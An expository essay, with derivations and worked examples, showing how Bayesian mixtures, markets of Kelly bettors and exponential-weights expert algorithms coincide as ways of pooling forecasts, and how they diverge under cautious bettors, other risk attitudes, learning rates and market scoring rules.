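# Markets, Bayesian mixtures and expert algorithms as models of bounded reasoning

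## Three ways to turn many opinions into one probability

Opinion pooling combines several probabilities for the same event into one. A weather office that averages five computer models does this, and anyone who looks up the odds on a betting exchange before an election relies on it. Pooling also serves as a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time could form beliefs. Such a reasoner cannot consider every possible explanation of what it sees or work out everything that follows from what it knows, but it can run a number of simple predictors, track their accuracy, and rely most on the ones that have done well.

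There are three well-developed ways to combine many predictors' opinions into one probability. The reasoner can weight the predictors by Bayes' rule, let them bet against each other and read off the market price, or use an algorithm that guarantees a total score close to the best predictor's. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that all three produce the same probabilities under fairly special conditions. Most of the interesting differences between them appear when those conditions fail.

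### Experts, weights and a small example

In this literature, an expert is any rule that outputs a probability for the next event, such as a person's judgement, a large statistical model, or one line of code that always returns the same number. The forecaster pools these probabilities by giving each expert a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much that expert counts. The weights add up to 1.

Take two experts and a series of yes-or-no events. Expert A always gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. Expert B always gives it 0.4. The forecaster has no reason to prefer either and starts each with a weight of 0.5. The first event turns out yes and the second turns out no, though the forecaster learns each outcome only after making a forecast. The first forecast is the weighted average:

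0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

Neither expert changes its probability, so any learning must come from changing the weights. The three methods differ in what a weight represents and why it changes.

### The Bayesian mixture

In a Bayesian mixture each expert doubles as a hypothesis, a candidate description of the process that generates the events. Its weight is the probability that the description is true. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and gives "yes" the probability pᵢ, the mixture's forecast is

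p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

which is the average worked out above. When the answer is yes, the weight of hypothesis i changes from wᵢ to

wᵢpᵢ / p

After each outcome, the forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the outcome, then divides by the mixture's probability for the outcome so that the weights still add up to 1. After a no, the new weight is wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p). This is Bayes' theorem for a finite list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. The weights before and after the outcome are the prior and posterior probabilities. A hypothesis gains weight whenever it gave the outcome a higher probability than the mixture did. If it gave the outcome zero probability, its weight drops to zero and stays there.

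The formula works for a list of any length, even an infinite one. In Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, the mixture contains every environment that a computer program could generate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes these environments as an infinite class of "experts", one of which will do well in whatever computable world the forecaster inhabits. However, no computer can calculate the resulting forecast.

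Reading weights as probabilities of truth implicitly assumes that one of the hypotheses on the list is true. On this reading, a forecaster who gives A and B half the weight each is certain that the chance of a yes is either exactly 0.8 or exactly 0.4. Hardly anyone would believe that of a real series of events. Statisticians call it misspecification when every hypothesis on the list is false, which is the normal case for a reasoner with a short list of simple predictors.

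### The betting market

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay 1 if a claim turns out to be true and 0 otherwise. A share's price therefore lies between 0 and 1, and people read it as the market's probability for the claim. If the price is 0.6, someone who thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true will want to buy, since the share is worth 0.8 to them, while someone who thinks it is 40% likely will want to sell.

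In the market that Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed, an auctioneer matches buyers with sellers and makes neither profit nor loss. The price settles where the number of shares people want to buy equals the number others want to sell. Participants take the price as given and do not consider what it might reveal about other people's information. Each participant's wealth acts as the weight on their opinion, so richer participants can move the price further. When a claim resolves, money passes from those who were wrong to those who were right, whose opinions then count for more in the next price.

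How much each participant's opinion affects the market price depends on how boldly they bet. The standard assumption is that everyone is a Kelly bettor, who stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of that wealth. If A and B each hold half the money and both bet this way, the price for the first event is again 0.6.

A trader here is any rule that takes prices as input and outputs purchases and sales. This is a broader notion than an expert, because a trader need not assign probabilities. For example, a trader can buy the cheaper of two claims that mean the same thing and sell the more expensive one, without forecasting whether either is true.

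### The expert algorithm

Researchers had often observed that a market price predicts better than the average participant. Beygelzimer and colleagues compared the price with the best participant, which is a harder test. This comparison comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning in which researchers compare experts' total scores without trying to determine which expert is right.

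The set-up is a repeated game. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) describes a version in which the learner receives a prediction from each expert before making its own. An adversary then chooses the outcome, and the learner sees its own loss and each expert's. The outcomes need not come from a stable process. The adversary may know the learner's method and choose outcomes to increase the learner's loss.

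A common measure of loss is log loss, which is ln(1/p) for a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened. The loss is about 0.11 if the forecaster gave the outcome a probability of 0.9, about 0.69 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. It is infinite if the forecaster gave the outcome zero probability. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best expert in hindsight.

The exponential weights algorithm, also called Hedge, keeps a weight on every expert and shrinks it exponentially as that expert's losses accumulate, at a rate set by a constant η. This is safer than copying whichever expert has the best record so far, because an adversary can change the leader every round so that the forecaster always copies an expert just before it fails. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) states the standard guarantee, which holds for a family of loss functions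 that includes log loss. Regret, the forecaster's total loss minus the expert's, is at most (1/η) ln(1/πᵢ) against an expert with starting weight πᵢ. For log loss η can be 1, so a forecaster who starts a thousand experts on equal weights will finish at most ln 1000, or about 6.9, behind the best of them, regardless of the number of rounds.

This guarantee is strong, but it only compares the forecaster with the best expert. If all thousand experts are poor, the forecaster is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the least poor of them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies forecasters that try to match the best fixed weighting of the experts in hindsight. This benchmark is harder to match because the allowed weightings include putting all the weight on the single best expert. Other weightings can do better than that, for example by combining two poor experts who err in opposite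 directions.

### Why a limited reasoner cannot obey the laws of probability

So far the events have been things in the world, which a forecaster learns about by waiting. A reasoner with limited computing time is also unsure about things it could in principle work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss set the input. This is empirical uncertainty, and only looking at the coin will remove it. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the person is unsure only because they have not done the calculation. More thinking would remove this logical uncertainty.

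Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, since B is true in every case in which A is. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose it is true. A mathematical truth follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they agree with the laws of probability and logic, must therefore be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its denial. The coherent probability of B is therefore either 1 or 0, not the 10% most people would give.

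The same reasoning requires a coherent reasoner to be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted 2012), Hacking considers a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, that person has to compute the digit, even when the computing costs more than the prize.

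The trouble extends to learning, because Bayes' rule changes beliefs only in response to new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry describes the case of Einstein in 1915. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory does not predict. Einstein worked out that general relativity does predict the drift, and rightly became more confident in the theory. But he had made no new observation, and under Bayes' rule, evidence that someone is already sure of changes nothing. On a strict reading of the rule, the calculation should not have changed his confidence.

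### The Dutch book argument

The best-known objection to letting a limited reasoner break the law about implication is that breaking the laws of probability costs money. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. It relies on a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable by a person's own probabilities but together lose money however things turn out.

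If a person gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its denial 0.30, they will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. They have then spent $105, and exactly one ticket will pay out, so they lose $5 whatever happens. The general theorem is that any betting odds that violate the laws of probability allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that odds that obey the laws allow no such set if the number of bets is finite.

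Suppose a person will buy or sell shares in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, anyone who buys a share from them makes 90 cents. If it isn't, anyone who sells them a share makes 10 cents. The digit could not have been different, so the classical argument treats this as a sure loss of the same kind as the $5. The only safe price is $1 if the digit is a 7 and $0 if it isn't, and the person has to know which. Avoiding sure losses on all such bets would therefore require knowing all of mathematics.

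Yet the two losses differ in practice, because anyone who can add will spot the $5, while only someone who has computed the digit can exploit the 10-cent price on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, following Kennedy and Chihara (1979), notes that incoherent odds may go unpunished when the book against them depends on a very complicated logical truth. No general procedure can decide whether a sentence is a logical truth, so no bookmaker could catch every such mistake. The entry adds that a middling probability may be more rational when it reflects the evidence a person has. This suggests that the classical argument goes wrong in imagining a bookmaker with unlimited powers, but we can drop that bookmaker and still hold that good beliefs should be hard to bet against.

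Philosophers have also tried to weaken the requirement by counting a situation as possible for a person until that person's own reasoning has ruled it out. A Dutch book then has to lose the person money in every situation still open, so the 10-cent price is safe for anyone who has not computed the digit. But someone who has not noticed that C is the claim "A or B" may also give C a lower probability than A, and the theory gives no rule for choosing C's probability before they notice. Garrabrant and colleagues make much the same complaint about proposals that suspend the law until someone has proved the implication. *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* concludes that some proposals only replace logical omniscience with another idealization, and that the field still lacked a satisfying way to avoid assuming omniscience.

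Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting test but limited it to traders that run in polynomial time. Their logical inductor is a sequence of prices for mathematical claims that no such trader can exploit, meaning that none can have unbounded possible profits while risking only a bounded loss.

### What the comparison has to settle

Pooling lets a limited reasoner avoid part of the problem. An expert that assigns 0.1 to every claim of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" takes almost no time to run. The pool can give it weight based on its accuracy on digits the reasoner has already computed, without anyone checking that its probabilities are consistent with the rest of mathematics. This does not work for a Bayesian mixture in which each hypothesis is a fully coherent set of probabilities over mathematical claims, because each hypothesis is then certain of every theorem, and so is their average.

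The methods guarantee different kinds of accuracy. The Bayesian reading is most persuasive when one of the hypotheses is true. A regret bound doesn't need that assumption, but it guarantees accuracy only relative to the available experts. The guarantees for logical inductors hold in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. The methods differ even more in the computation they require. Exponential weights needs one small update per expert per round, while no computer can calculate Solomonoff's mixture, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

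The standard regret bound holds even when an adversary picks the outcomes, but hostile experts are a separate problem. An expert trying to influence the forecast might predict well for a thousand rounds in order to mislead on the next one. The choice of design also matters for people who want to check why an AI system built on it believes what it does. A list of weights over named hypotheses, a table of prices and a record of trades each allow different checks.

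## When betting, Bayes' rule and expert algorithms are the same calculation

The proof that the three methods can coincide starts from a rule about how much of one's money to bet.

### How much to bet

Repeatedly betting everything on a favourable gamble gives the highest expected winnings, but the first loss leaves the gambler broke. Betting very little is safe but earns almost nothing. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out the stake that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run when winnings can be reinvested. In his example, a gambler receives baseball results over a private but noisy wire and can still bet on the games at even money. If the wire is right 80% of the time, the best stake is 60% of the gambler's money on every game, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

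Each bet multiplies the gambler's capital by some factor, so the logarithm of the capital is a sum, and over many independent bets the average term approaches its expected value. A gambler who maximizes expected log wealth will therefore, with probability one, eventually overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. Kelly insisted that this does not depend on how the gambler values money. A gambler who could bet only one dollar a week, with no reinvestment, should instead maximize expected winnings each week.

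To carry this over to a prediction market, write pₘ for the price of a share in "yes". A bettor with wealth w who gives yes the probability p and spends a fraction f of that wealth on shares will end up with

w(1 − f + f/pₘ) after a yes, and w(1 − f) after a no.

The expected logarithm of wealth is then

p ln(1 − f + f/pₘ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f) + ln w

and setting its derivative with respect to f to zero gives the Kelly fraction

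f = (p − pₘ) / (1 − pₘ).

At a price of 0.5 and a belief of 0.8, this fraction is 0.6, as it was for the gambler with the wire. A bettor whose probability is below the price buys shares in "no" at 1 − pₘ each, and spends the fraction (pₘ − p)/pₘ of their wealth. A bettor who agrees with the price does not bet.

More simply, the bettor puts a fraction p of their wealth on yes and 1 − p on no, whatever the price. One share in yes and one in no together cost 1 and always pay 1, so the overlapping part of the two bets cancels, leaving the bet given by the formula. Kelly was surprised that the gambler can ignore the posted odds.

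### The price and the payouts

Beygelzimer and colleagues put many such bettors into one market. Bettor i has wealth wᵢ and belief pᵢ, and all the wealth adds up to 1. Dividing the money spent by the price gives the number of shares in yes that bettor i wants:

qᵢ = wᵢ(pᵢ − pₘ) / (pₘ(1 − pₘ)).

A negative number means that the bettor sells, which amounts to buying shares in no. The market clears when purchases match sales, so the qᵢ must add up to zero. Every qᵢ has the same denominator, which drops out and leaves Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − pₘ) = 0. Since the wealth adds up to 1,

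pₘ = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. This is the forecast of a Bayesian mixture with wealth in the place of probability.

For the full equivalence, wealth also has to change in the way that Bayes' rule changes probabilities. A bettor who holds qᵢ shares gains qᵢ(1 − pₘ) if the answer is yes and loses qᵢpₘ if it is no. Substituting the formula for qᵢ gives a new wealth of

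wᵢpᵢ / pₘ after a yes, and wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − pₘ) after a no.

These are the posterior probabilities of a hypothesis with prior probability wᵢ. The payouts produce them even though nobody in the market has applied Bayes' rule or changed their mind.

In a market with two experts, A always gives yes a probability of 0.8 and B always gives it 0.4. Each starts with 0.5, so the first price of yes is 0.6, the average of their probabilities. A's Kelly fraction is 0.2/0.4, or one half, so A spends 0.25 on 0.417 shares in yes. B's is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so B spends 0.167 on 0.417 shares in no, at 0.4 each. The winner collects both stakes, which total 0.417. If the answer is yes, A ends up with 0.667 and B with 0.333. Bayes' rule gives A the same weight, 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 0.667.

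| Round | Price of yes | A stakes | B stakes | Shares traded | Outcome | A's wealth after | B's wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.417 | Yes | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.400 | No | 0.400 | 0.600 |

The second price is higher only because A is richer. After the no outcome, B overtakes A, although each has won one round. A had given no a probability of just 0.2, so it lost more in the second round than B had lost in the first. The third price would be 0.56.

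A small market of Kelly bettors can also act as a single bettor in a larger one. In the first round, A and B together put 0.6 on yes and 0.4 on no, as would a single Kelly bettor who had all the money and gave yes a probability of 0.6. An outsider who traded with the pair could not distinguish them from one Bayesian whose prior was split evenly between A's view and B's. This stays true in later rounds because A's and B's shares of their joint wealth keep matching that Bayesian's posterior.

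### Why the price stays close to the best expert

The regret bound takes a few more lines. In each round, a bettor's wealth changes by a ratio: the probability the bettor gave to what happened, divided by the market's price for it. Write L for the market's total log loss after any number of rounds and Lᵢ for bettor i's. Multiplying the ratios together gives bettor i a final wealth of

wᵢ e^(L − Lᵢ).

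The auctioneer neither adds money nor takes any out, so the total is still 1 and no bettor can have more than that. Hence wᵢ e^(L − Lᵢ) ≤ 1, and taking logarithms,

L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ).

The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them. To raise the market's loss above expert i's, the adversary must choose outcomes that expert i considered more likely than the price implied. Each such outcome increases expert i's share of the wealth and moves the price towards expert i's probability. If expert i owned all the wealth, the two would be equal, and the adversary could not increase the gap in losses any further.

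In the example, the market's log loss is ln(1/0.6) + ln(1/0.333), or 1.609. A's is 1.833 and B's is 1.427. B is the better expert in hindsight, so the regret is 1.609 − 1.427 = 0.182, well below the limit of ln 2, or 0.693. The regret equals ln(0.6/0.5), the logarithm of the factor by which B's wealth grew, and the same relation holds for any expert in the market.

Another way to see the bound is to look at the whole sequence at once. A gave "yes, then no" a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and B gave it 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The market gave it 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.20, which is halfway between them. Zhdanov and Vovk (2009), in *Competing with Gaussian linear experts*, prove the general form of this:

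L = −ln Σ wᵢ e^(−Lᵢ).

Here e^(−Lᵢ) is the probability that expert i gave to the whole sequence, so the market's probability for the sequence is the average of the experts', weighted by their starting wealth. This average is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them, which gives the bound again. The identity also shows that the bound is loose when several experts tie for the best record. If ten experts out of a thousand tie, their terms add up, and the market finishes at most ln 100, or 4.6, behind them, while the bound for a single expert allows ln 1000, or 6.9.

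Two bettors' relative wealth depends only on their starting wealth and the difference between their log losses, since the market's own loss cancels. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, use this to connect regret with an old question in economics about which investors survive competition. In their market, each round's outcome is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An investor keeps a lasting share of the wealth if and only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant. This standard is stricter than the one machine-learning researchers usually apply. If one investor's regret after T rounds is ln T and another's is 2 ln T, both investors' average regret per round shrinks to zero, so both would normally count as successful learners. But the second investor's wealth relative to the first's falls in proportion to 1/T, so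 if they start with equal wealth, the second has a thousandth as much as the first after a thousand rounds.

How fast money changes hands depends on how much the bettors know. Kelly's paper showed that a gambler's best growth rate at fair odds equals the rate at which the wire carries information. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to language-model agents that divide their wealth over the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities. If the outcome is a hidden coin toss, an agent that sees the coin perfectly has 0.693 units of information per round, measured in natural logarithms. An agent whose view is wrong 10% of the time has 0.368, and one whose view is wrong 25% of the time has 0.131. If the agents bet according to the correct probabilities, the perfect observer's log wealth grows faster than the 10% observer's by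 an average of 0.325 per round, which makes it about 26 times as rich after ten rounds.

### A hundred bettors who never change their minds

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. They drew each bettor's belief about that probability at random between 0 and 1 and kept it fixed.

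After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times. A bettor with belief p then had wealth proportional to p¹⁰(1 − p)⁵, regardless of the order of the outcomes. This is the shape of a Beta(11, 6) distribution, which is also the posterior of a statistician who started with a uniform prior over the event's probability and saw 10 successes in 15 trials. The simulated wealth matched this distribution almost perfectly. The distribution peaks at 2/3, and the price was close to its mean, 11/17 or about 0.65.

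The algebra already requires the close fit, so the fit is not independent evidence for the theorem. The simulation mainly confirms that 100 random beliefs are enough to approximate a uniform prior. It also shows that, in a short run, a bettor with a wrong belief can end up wealthier than one with the correct belief. The true chance was 0.5, but after those 15 rounds a bettor who believed 0.65 would have 2.3 times the wealth of one who believed 0.5. Any Bayesian with the same prior and data would have been misled as much as the market was. More data corrects such errors, and over 150 rounds the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely.

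### The same update in expert algorithms

After every round, the exponential weights algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss). Under log loss with η = 1, the multiplier for an expert that assigned probability pᵢ to the outcome is e^(−ln(1/pᵢ)), which equals pᵢ. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢpᵢ, which is Bayes' rule.

That settles the weights, but an expert algorithm also needs a rule for turning them into a forecast. Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm, from 1990, supplies one that covers many kinds of loss. The forecast must satisfy

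loss ≤ −(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ e^(−η × lossᵢ)

whichever outcome occurs. For log loss with η = 1, the condition for a yes says that the forecast p must be at least Σ wᵢpᵢ. The condition for a no says that p must be at most Σ wᵢpᵢ. Only the weighted average meets both, so the algorithm has to forecast the market price.

Kalnishkan (2009), in *The Aggregating Algorithm and Laissez-Faire Investment*, derives Vovk's algorithm from an investment problem. An investor divides some capital among several experts and lets each invest only what it has earned. In the case relevant here, there are two assets, yes and no, and in each round one becomes worthless while the other keeps its value. An expert that puts 80% of its capital into yes keeps that 80% after a yes and loses the rest. Starting with 0.5 each, A and B would have 0.08 and 0.12 left after a yes and a no. These are 40% and 60% of what remains, as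 in the market. The algorithm extends the idea to other kinds of loss by treating e^(−η × loss) as an expert's notional capital. For log loss, Kalnishkan notes that it cannot beat the bound this investment policy already achieves.

Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014), in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, describe the update as a compromise. The forecaster picks new weights w′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

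Σ w′ᵢ × lossᵢ + Σ w′ᵢ ln(w′ᵢ/wᵢ).

The first part is the average loss on the latest outcome under the new weights. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new weights have moved from the old ones. After the first yes, keeping A and B at equal weights gives a total of 0.570, and moving all the weight to A gives 0.916. The Bayesian weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the lowest possible total, 0.511, which is also the market's log loss for that round. The regret bound limits the extra loss from not knowing at the start which expert to trust. Its ln(1/wᵢ) term is the divergence between the starting weights and putting all the weight on expert i.

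| Bayesian mixture | Market of Kelly bettors | Exponential weights, log loss, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | Starting wealth | Starting weight |
| Mixture forecast | Market price | Algorithm's forecast |
| Multiply by the probability given to the outcome, then rescale | Pay out the winning shares | Multiply by e^(−loss), then rescale |

Zhdanov and Vovk trace the log-loss version of the expert algorithm to work by DeSantis and colleagues in 1988 and call it the Bayesian Algorithm. *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* lists it as a special case of Vovk's algorithm, together with the Weighted Majority Algorithm, an early method for yes-or-no predictions. For Zhdanov and Vovk, the main difference from ordinary Bayesian learning is that the experts need not follow any strategy. A human forecaster who switches methods halfway through without explanation can still have a weight,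 and the regret bound still applies to that forecaster.

### The conditions the proof uses

The market half of the equivalence needs more than the algebra for weights does, because people or programs have to behave in a particular way for the payouts to come out right. The derivation relies on these conditions:

- Every bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. If some are more cautious and stake only part of the Kelly fraction, the price becomes a different average.
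- Bettors take the price as given and learn nothing from it. This is hard to believe of A and B, who each hold half the money and could easily notice that their own orders move the price.
- Stakes are fractions of current wealth, and winnings stay in the market. There are no fees, either. Kelly showed that once a racetrack keeps a cut, the gambler can no longer cancel bets for free by backing both sides, and the simple rule of betting one's beliefs fails.
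- Each bet settles before the next one opens.
- Exactly one of the listed outcomes happens. There can be more than two of them, and the formulas then apply to each outcome's price separately.
- Every expert gives a complete forecast in every round, with a probability for each outcome.

The condition about settlement matters when bettors revise their forecasts and trade again while earlier bets are still open. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) studies Kelly bettors in this situation. In its example, Bob and Alice start with $50 each and bet on a basketball game. Bob gives the home team an 80% chance of winning and Alice gives it 50%, so they trade at a price of 65%. After the first quarter, Bob lowers his forecast to 50% and Alice keeps hers. Bob's holdings are worth about $45 at the new price of 50%, and Beuoy interprets this as a fall in Bob's credibility from 50%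 to 45%.

The formula behind that number has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the market value of a bettor's holdings as the prior. But the number is closer to an analogy than to a true posterior, because the game isn't over. A Bayesian would need to know how probable each forecaster had thought the events of the first quarter were, and we can't work that out from their forecasts of the final result.

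Wealth and log loss can also rank bettors differently in this setting. With prompt settlement, if two bettors start with equal wealth, the one with the lower total log loss always finishes richer. Beuoy simulated 10,000 games of a volleyball-like sport with two models, one that gave a team a 50% chance of winning each point and one that gave it 53%. When 50% was correct, the correct model finished with more wealth in 55.1% of games and had the lower average log loss in 49.9%. When 53% was correct, the figures were 76.3% and 80.5%.

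None of the conditions requires any expert to be right, so Kelly bettors' wealth follows Bayes' formula whatever the true probabilities are. If neither A nor B is right, B's 0.6 is still B's share of the money and the regret bound still holds, but 0.6 is not the probability that B is right. By contrast, *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which pools language models' predictions by having the models wager from budgets, assumes that the mixture's forecast equals the true probability to prove that the budgets match Bayesian posteriors.

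## What changes when the bettors or the scoring rule change

Gamblers who know the Kelly formula often stake only part of what it recommends, because the full stake makes their wealth swing widely and magnifies the effect of any error in their probabilities. This departs from the conditions of the proof, but it changes the price formula less than the other departures do.

### Cautious bettors

A fractional Kelly bettor picks a number λ between 0 and 1 and stakes λ times the Kelly amount. With wealth w, such a bettor trades exactly as a full Kelly bettor with wealth λw would. Putting λᵢwᵢ in place of wᵢ in the price formula, and rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, gives

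pₘ = Σ λᵢwᵢpᵢ / Σ λᵢwᵢ.

Beygelzimer and colleagues interpret λ as confidence, because staking a fraction λ of the full Kelly amount is equivalent to staking the full amount with the belief λp + (1 − λ)pₘ, a compromise between the bettor's own opinion p and the market's pₘ. The price is therefore an average of beliefs weighted by wealth times confidence, so caution reduces a bettor's influence whether or not it is justified. If A stakes the full Kelly amount and B only half of it, the first price in the running example is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4) / 0.75, or 0.667 instead of 0.6.

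When all bettors use the same λ, it cancels and the price is again the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, but money changes hands more slowly. With λ = 0.2, a yes outcome raises A's wealth from 0.5 to 0.533. Full Kelly betting, which matches Bayes' rule, would raise it to 0.667.

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 bettors with λ = 0.2 for everyone. The true probability was again 0.5, but the price did not settle over 150 rounds. It closely followed a discounted frequency in which each outcome counts 0.96 times as much as the one after it, a factor they chose by hand to fit the curve. At that rate an outcome loses half its influence in 17 rounds, and the discounted frequency of a fair coin keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.07 however long the series runs. The price kept moving partly because no bettor could lose more than a fifth of their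 wealth in one round, which kept wealth more evenly spread than in the Bayesian case. Discounting old outcomes would help if the true probability drifted, but here it was constant, so discounting only added noise.

A bettor who does not know how much to trust the market can learn λ. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest treating the bettor's forecast and the market price as two experts and reweighting them after each outcome. Following the market price means placing no bet, so a bettor who starts with equal weight on each can lose at most half their money.

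### Other attitudes to risk

Economists describe attitudes to risk with utility functions, and a Kelly bettor's utility is the logarithm of wealth. A bettor with constant absolute risk aversion instead stakes the same amount whether rich or poor. In a market of such bettors, the price is a weighted geometric average of their beliefs. If A and B are equally cautious, their odds of 4 to 1 and 2 to 3 average to about 1.63 to 1, a price of 0.62. The price stays the same as long as A and B keep their opinions, because winning does not make either of them bet more. A market can learn by transferring money between traders only if richer traders bet more.

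Stakes do grow with wealth under constant relative risk aversion, a family of utility functions with a parameter γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the logarithm, and higher values mean more caution. Massari (2020), in *Price Probabilities*, works out what prices such traders produce when they also plan how much to spend and save over an unlimited future. A trader's weight is proportional to

starting weight × (probability given to all past outcomes)^(1/γ).

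The market follows Bayes' rule only when γ = 1. With γ = 2 it updates as if each observation counted half as much, and with γ = 1/2 as if each observation had happened twice. The next price is calculated by raising each trader's probability to the power 1/γ, taking the weighted average, raising that average to the power γ, and rescaling so that the yes and no prices add up to 1.

Massari's example has two traders with equal starting weights, who believe that the chance of a yes is 1/3 and 2/3, while the outcomes alternate between yes and no. The price of a yes starts at 0.5 in every market. After the first yes, it rises to 0.593 with γ = 1/2, 0.556 under Bayes' rule and 0.529 with γ = 2. The next outcome is no, which returns the weights to their starting values. The market with γ = 2, whose price moves least, therefore accumulates about 0.057 less log loss than the Bayesian market every two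 rounds, for as long as the pattern continues.

More generally, Massari proves that if one trader's belief is correct, all these markets do about as well as Bayes' rule in the long run. A market with γ above 1 never falls behind Bayes' rule by more than a constant, and its lead grows without limit when the Bayesian posterior never settles on one hypothesis. With γ below 1, the opposite holds. The advantage depends on a gap in the list of beliefs. In this example, a Bayesian who added the hypothesis that the chance is 1/2 would soon overtake the cautious market. Massari replies that adding a hypothesis changes the information the forecaster starts with, so the comparison would no longer be between ways of using the same information. That is a fair reply about updating rules, but a forecaster who can add the missing hypothesis should still do so.

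### Learning rates and other kinds of loss

Massari's 1/γ affects the weights in the same way as η, the learning rate in exponential weights. A learning rate of 1 suits log loss, but other problems need a lower rate.

Suppose that experts recommend actions, such as routes to work, and that each action costs between 0 and 1. The forecaster follows one expert, chosen at random according to the weights, so its expected loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. If Lᵢ is expert i's total loss so far, Hedge gives it the weight

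wᵢ = e^(−ηLᵢ) / Σ e^(−ηLⱼ).

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, give the standard bound for T rounds:

regret ≤ ηT + (ln N)/η.

The term (ln N)/η is the price of starting undecided, and a faster rate reduces it. The term ηT is the price of overreacting to single rounds, and a faster rate increases it. Setting η to √(ln N / T) balances them and gives

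regret ≤ 2√(T ln N).

With a thousand experts and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.026 and the bound is 526, or about 0.053 per round. Over a million rounds, the bound per round falls to about 0.005. Under log loss, the bound for the whole series would be 6.9 for either number of rounds. A forecaster who does not know T in advance can restart the algorithm over periods that double in length, which increases the bound modestly.

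No algorithm could remove the square root. Suppose two experts always call opposite sides of a fair coin, with a loss of 1 for each wrong call. Over 10,000 tosses, any forecaster expects to lose 5,000, but the better of the two experts loses about 40 less than that on average, purely by luck. This gap grows with √T. Under log loss, a forecaster can limit its loss by giving a probability between the experts', but here it has to call heads or tails.

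### A market maker that learns from trades

Markets and exponential weights are also connected in a second way, which is easy to confuse with the Kelly result because the formula is the same. It comes from the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson designed for markets with too few traders to match buyers with sellers. A program called a market maker stands ready to trade with anyone. If traders hold qᵢ shares in outcome i, its price is

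pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σ e^(qⱼ/b),

where the operator chooses b. Each purchase raises the price, so the cost of a batch of shares is the resulting increase in b ln Σ e^(qⱼ/b).

On a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.5, a trader who buys 100 shares in yes pays 62.0 and moves the price to 0.731. If the answer is yes, the shares pay 100 and the profit is 38.0. In general, a trader who moves the price of the true outcome from p to p′ earns b ln(p′/p), which is negative if the trade lowered that price. A trader who cares only about the expected profit on this one trade does best by moving the price to their own probability.

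Each trader starts from the price the last one left, so the market maker's total loss depends only on the opening and final prices of the true outcome. If all N outcomes open at 1/N, the loss is at most b ln N, which is 69.3 here. With b = 1,000, the same purchase would move the price only to 0.525, but the market maker could lose up to 693.

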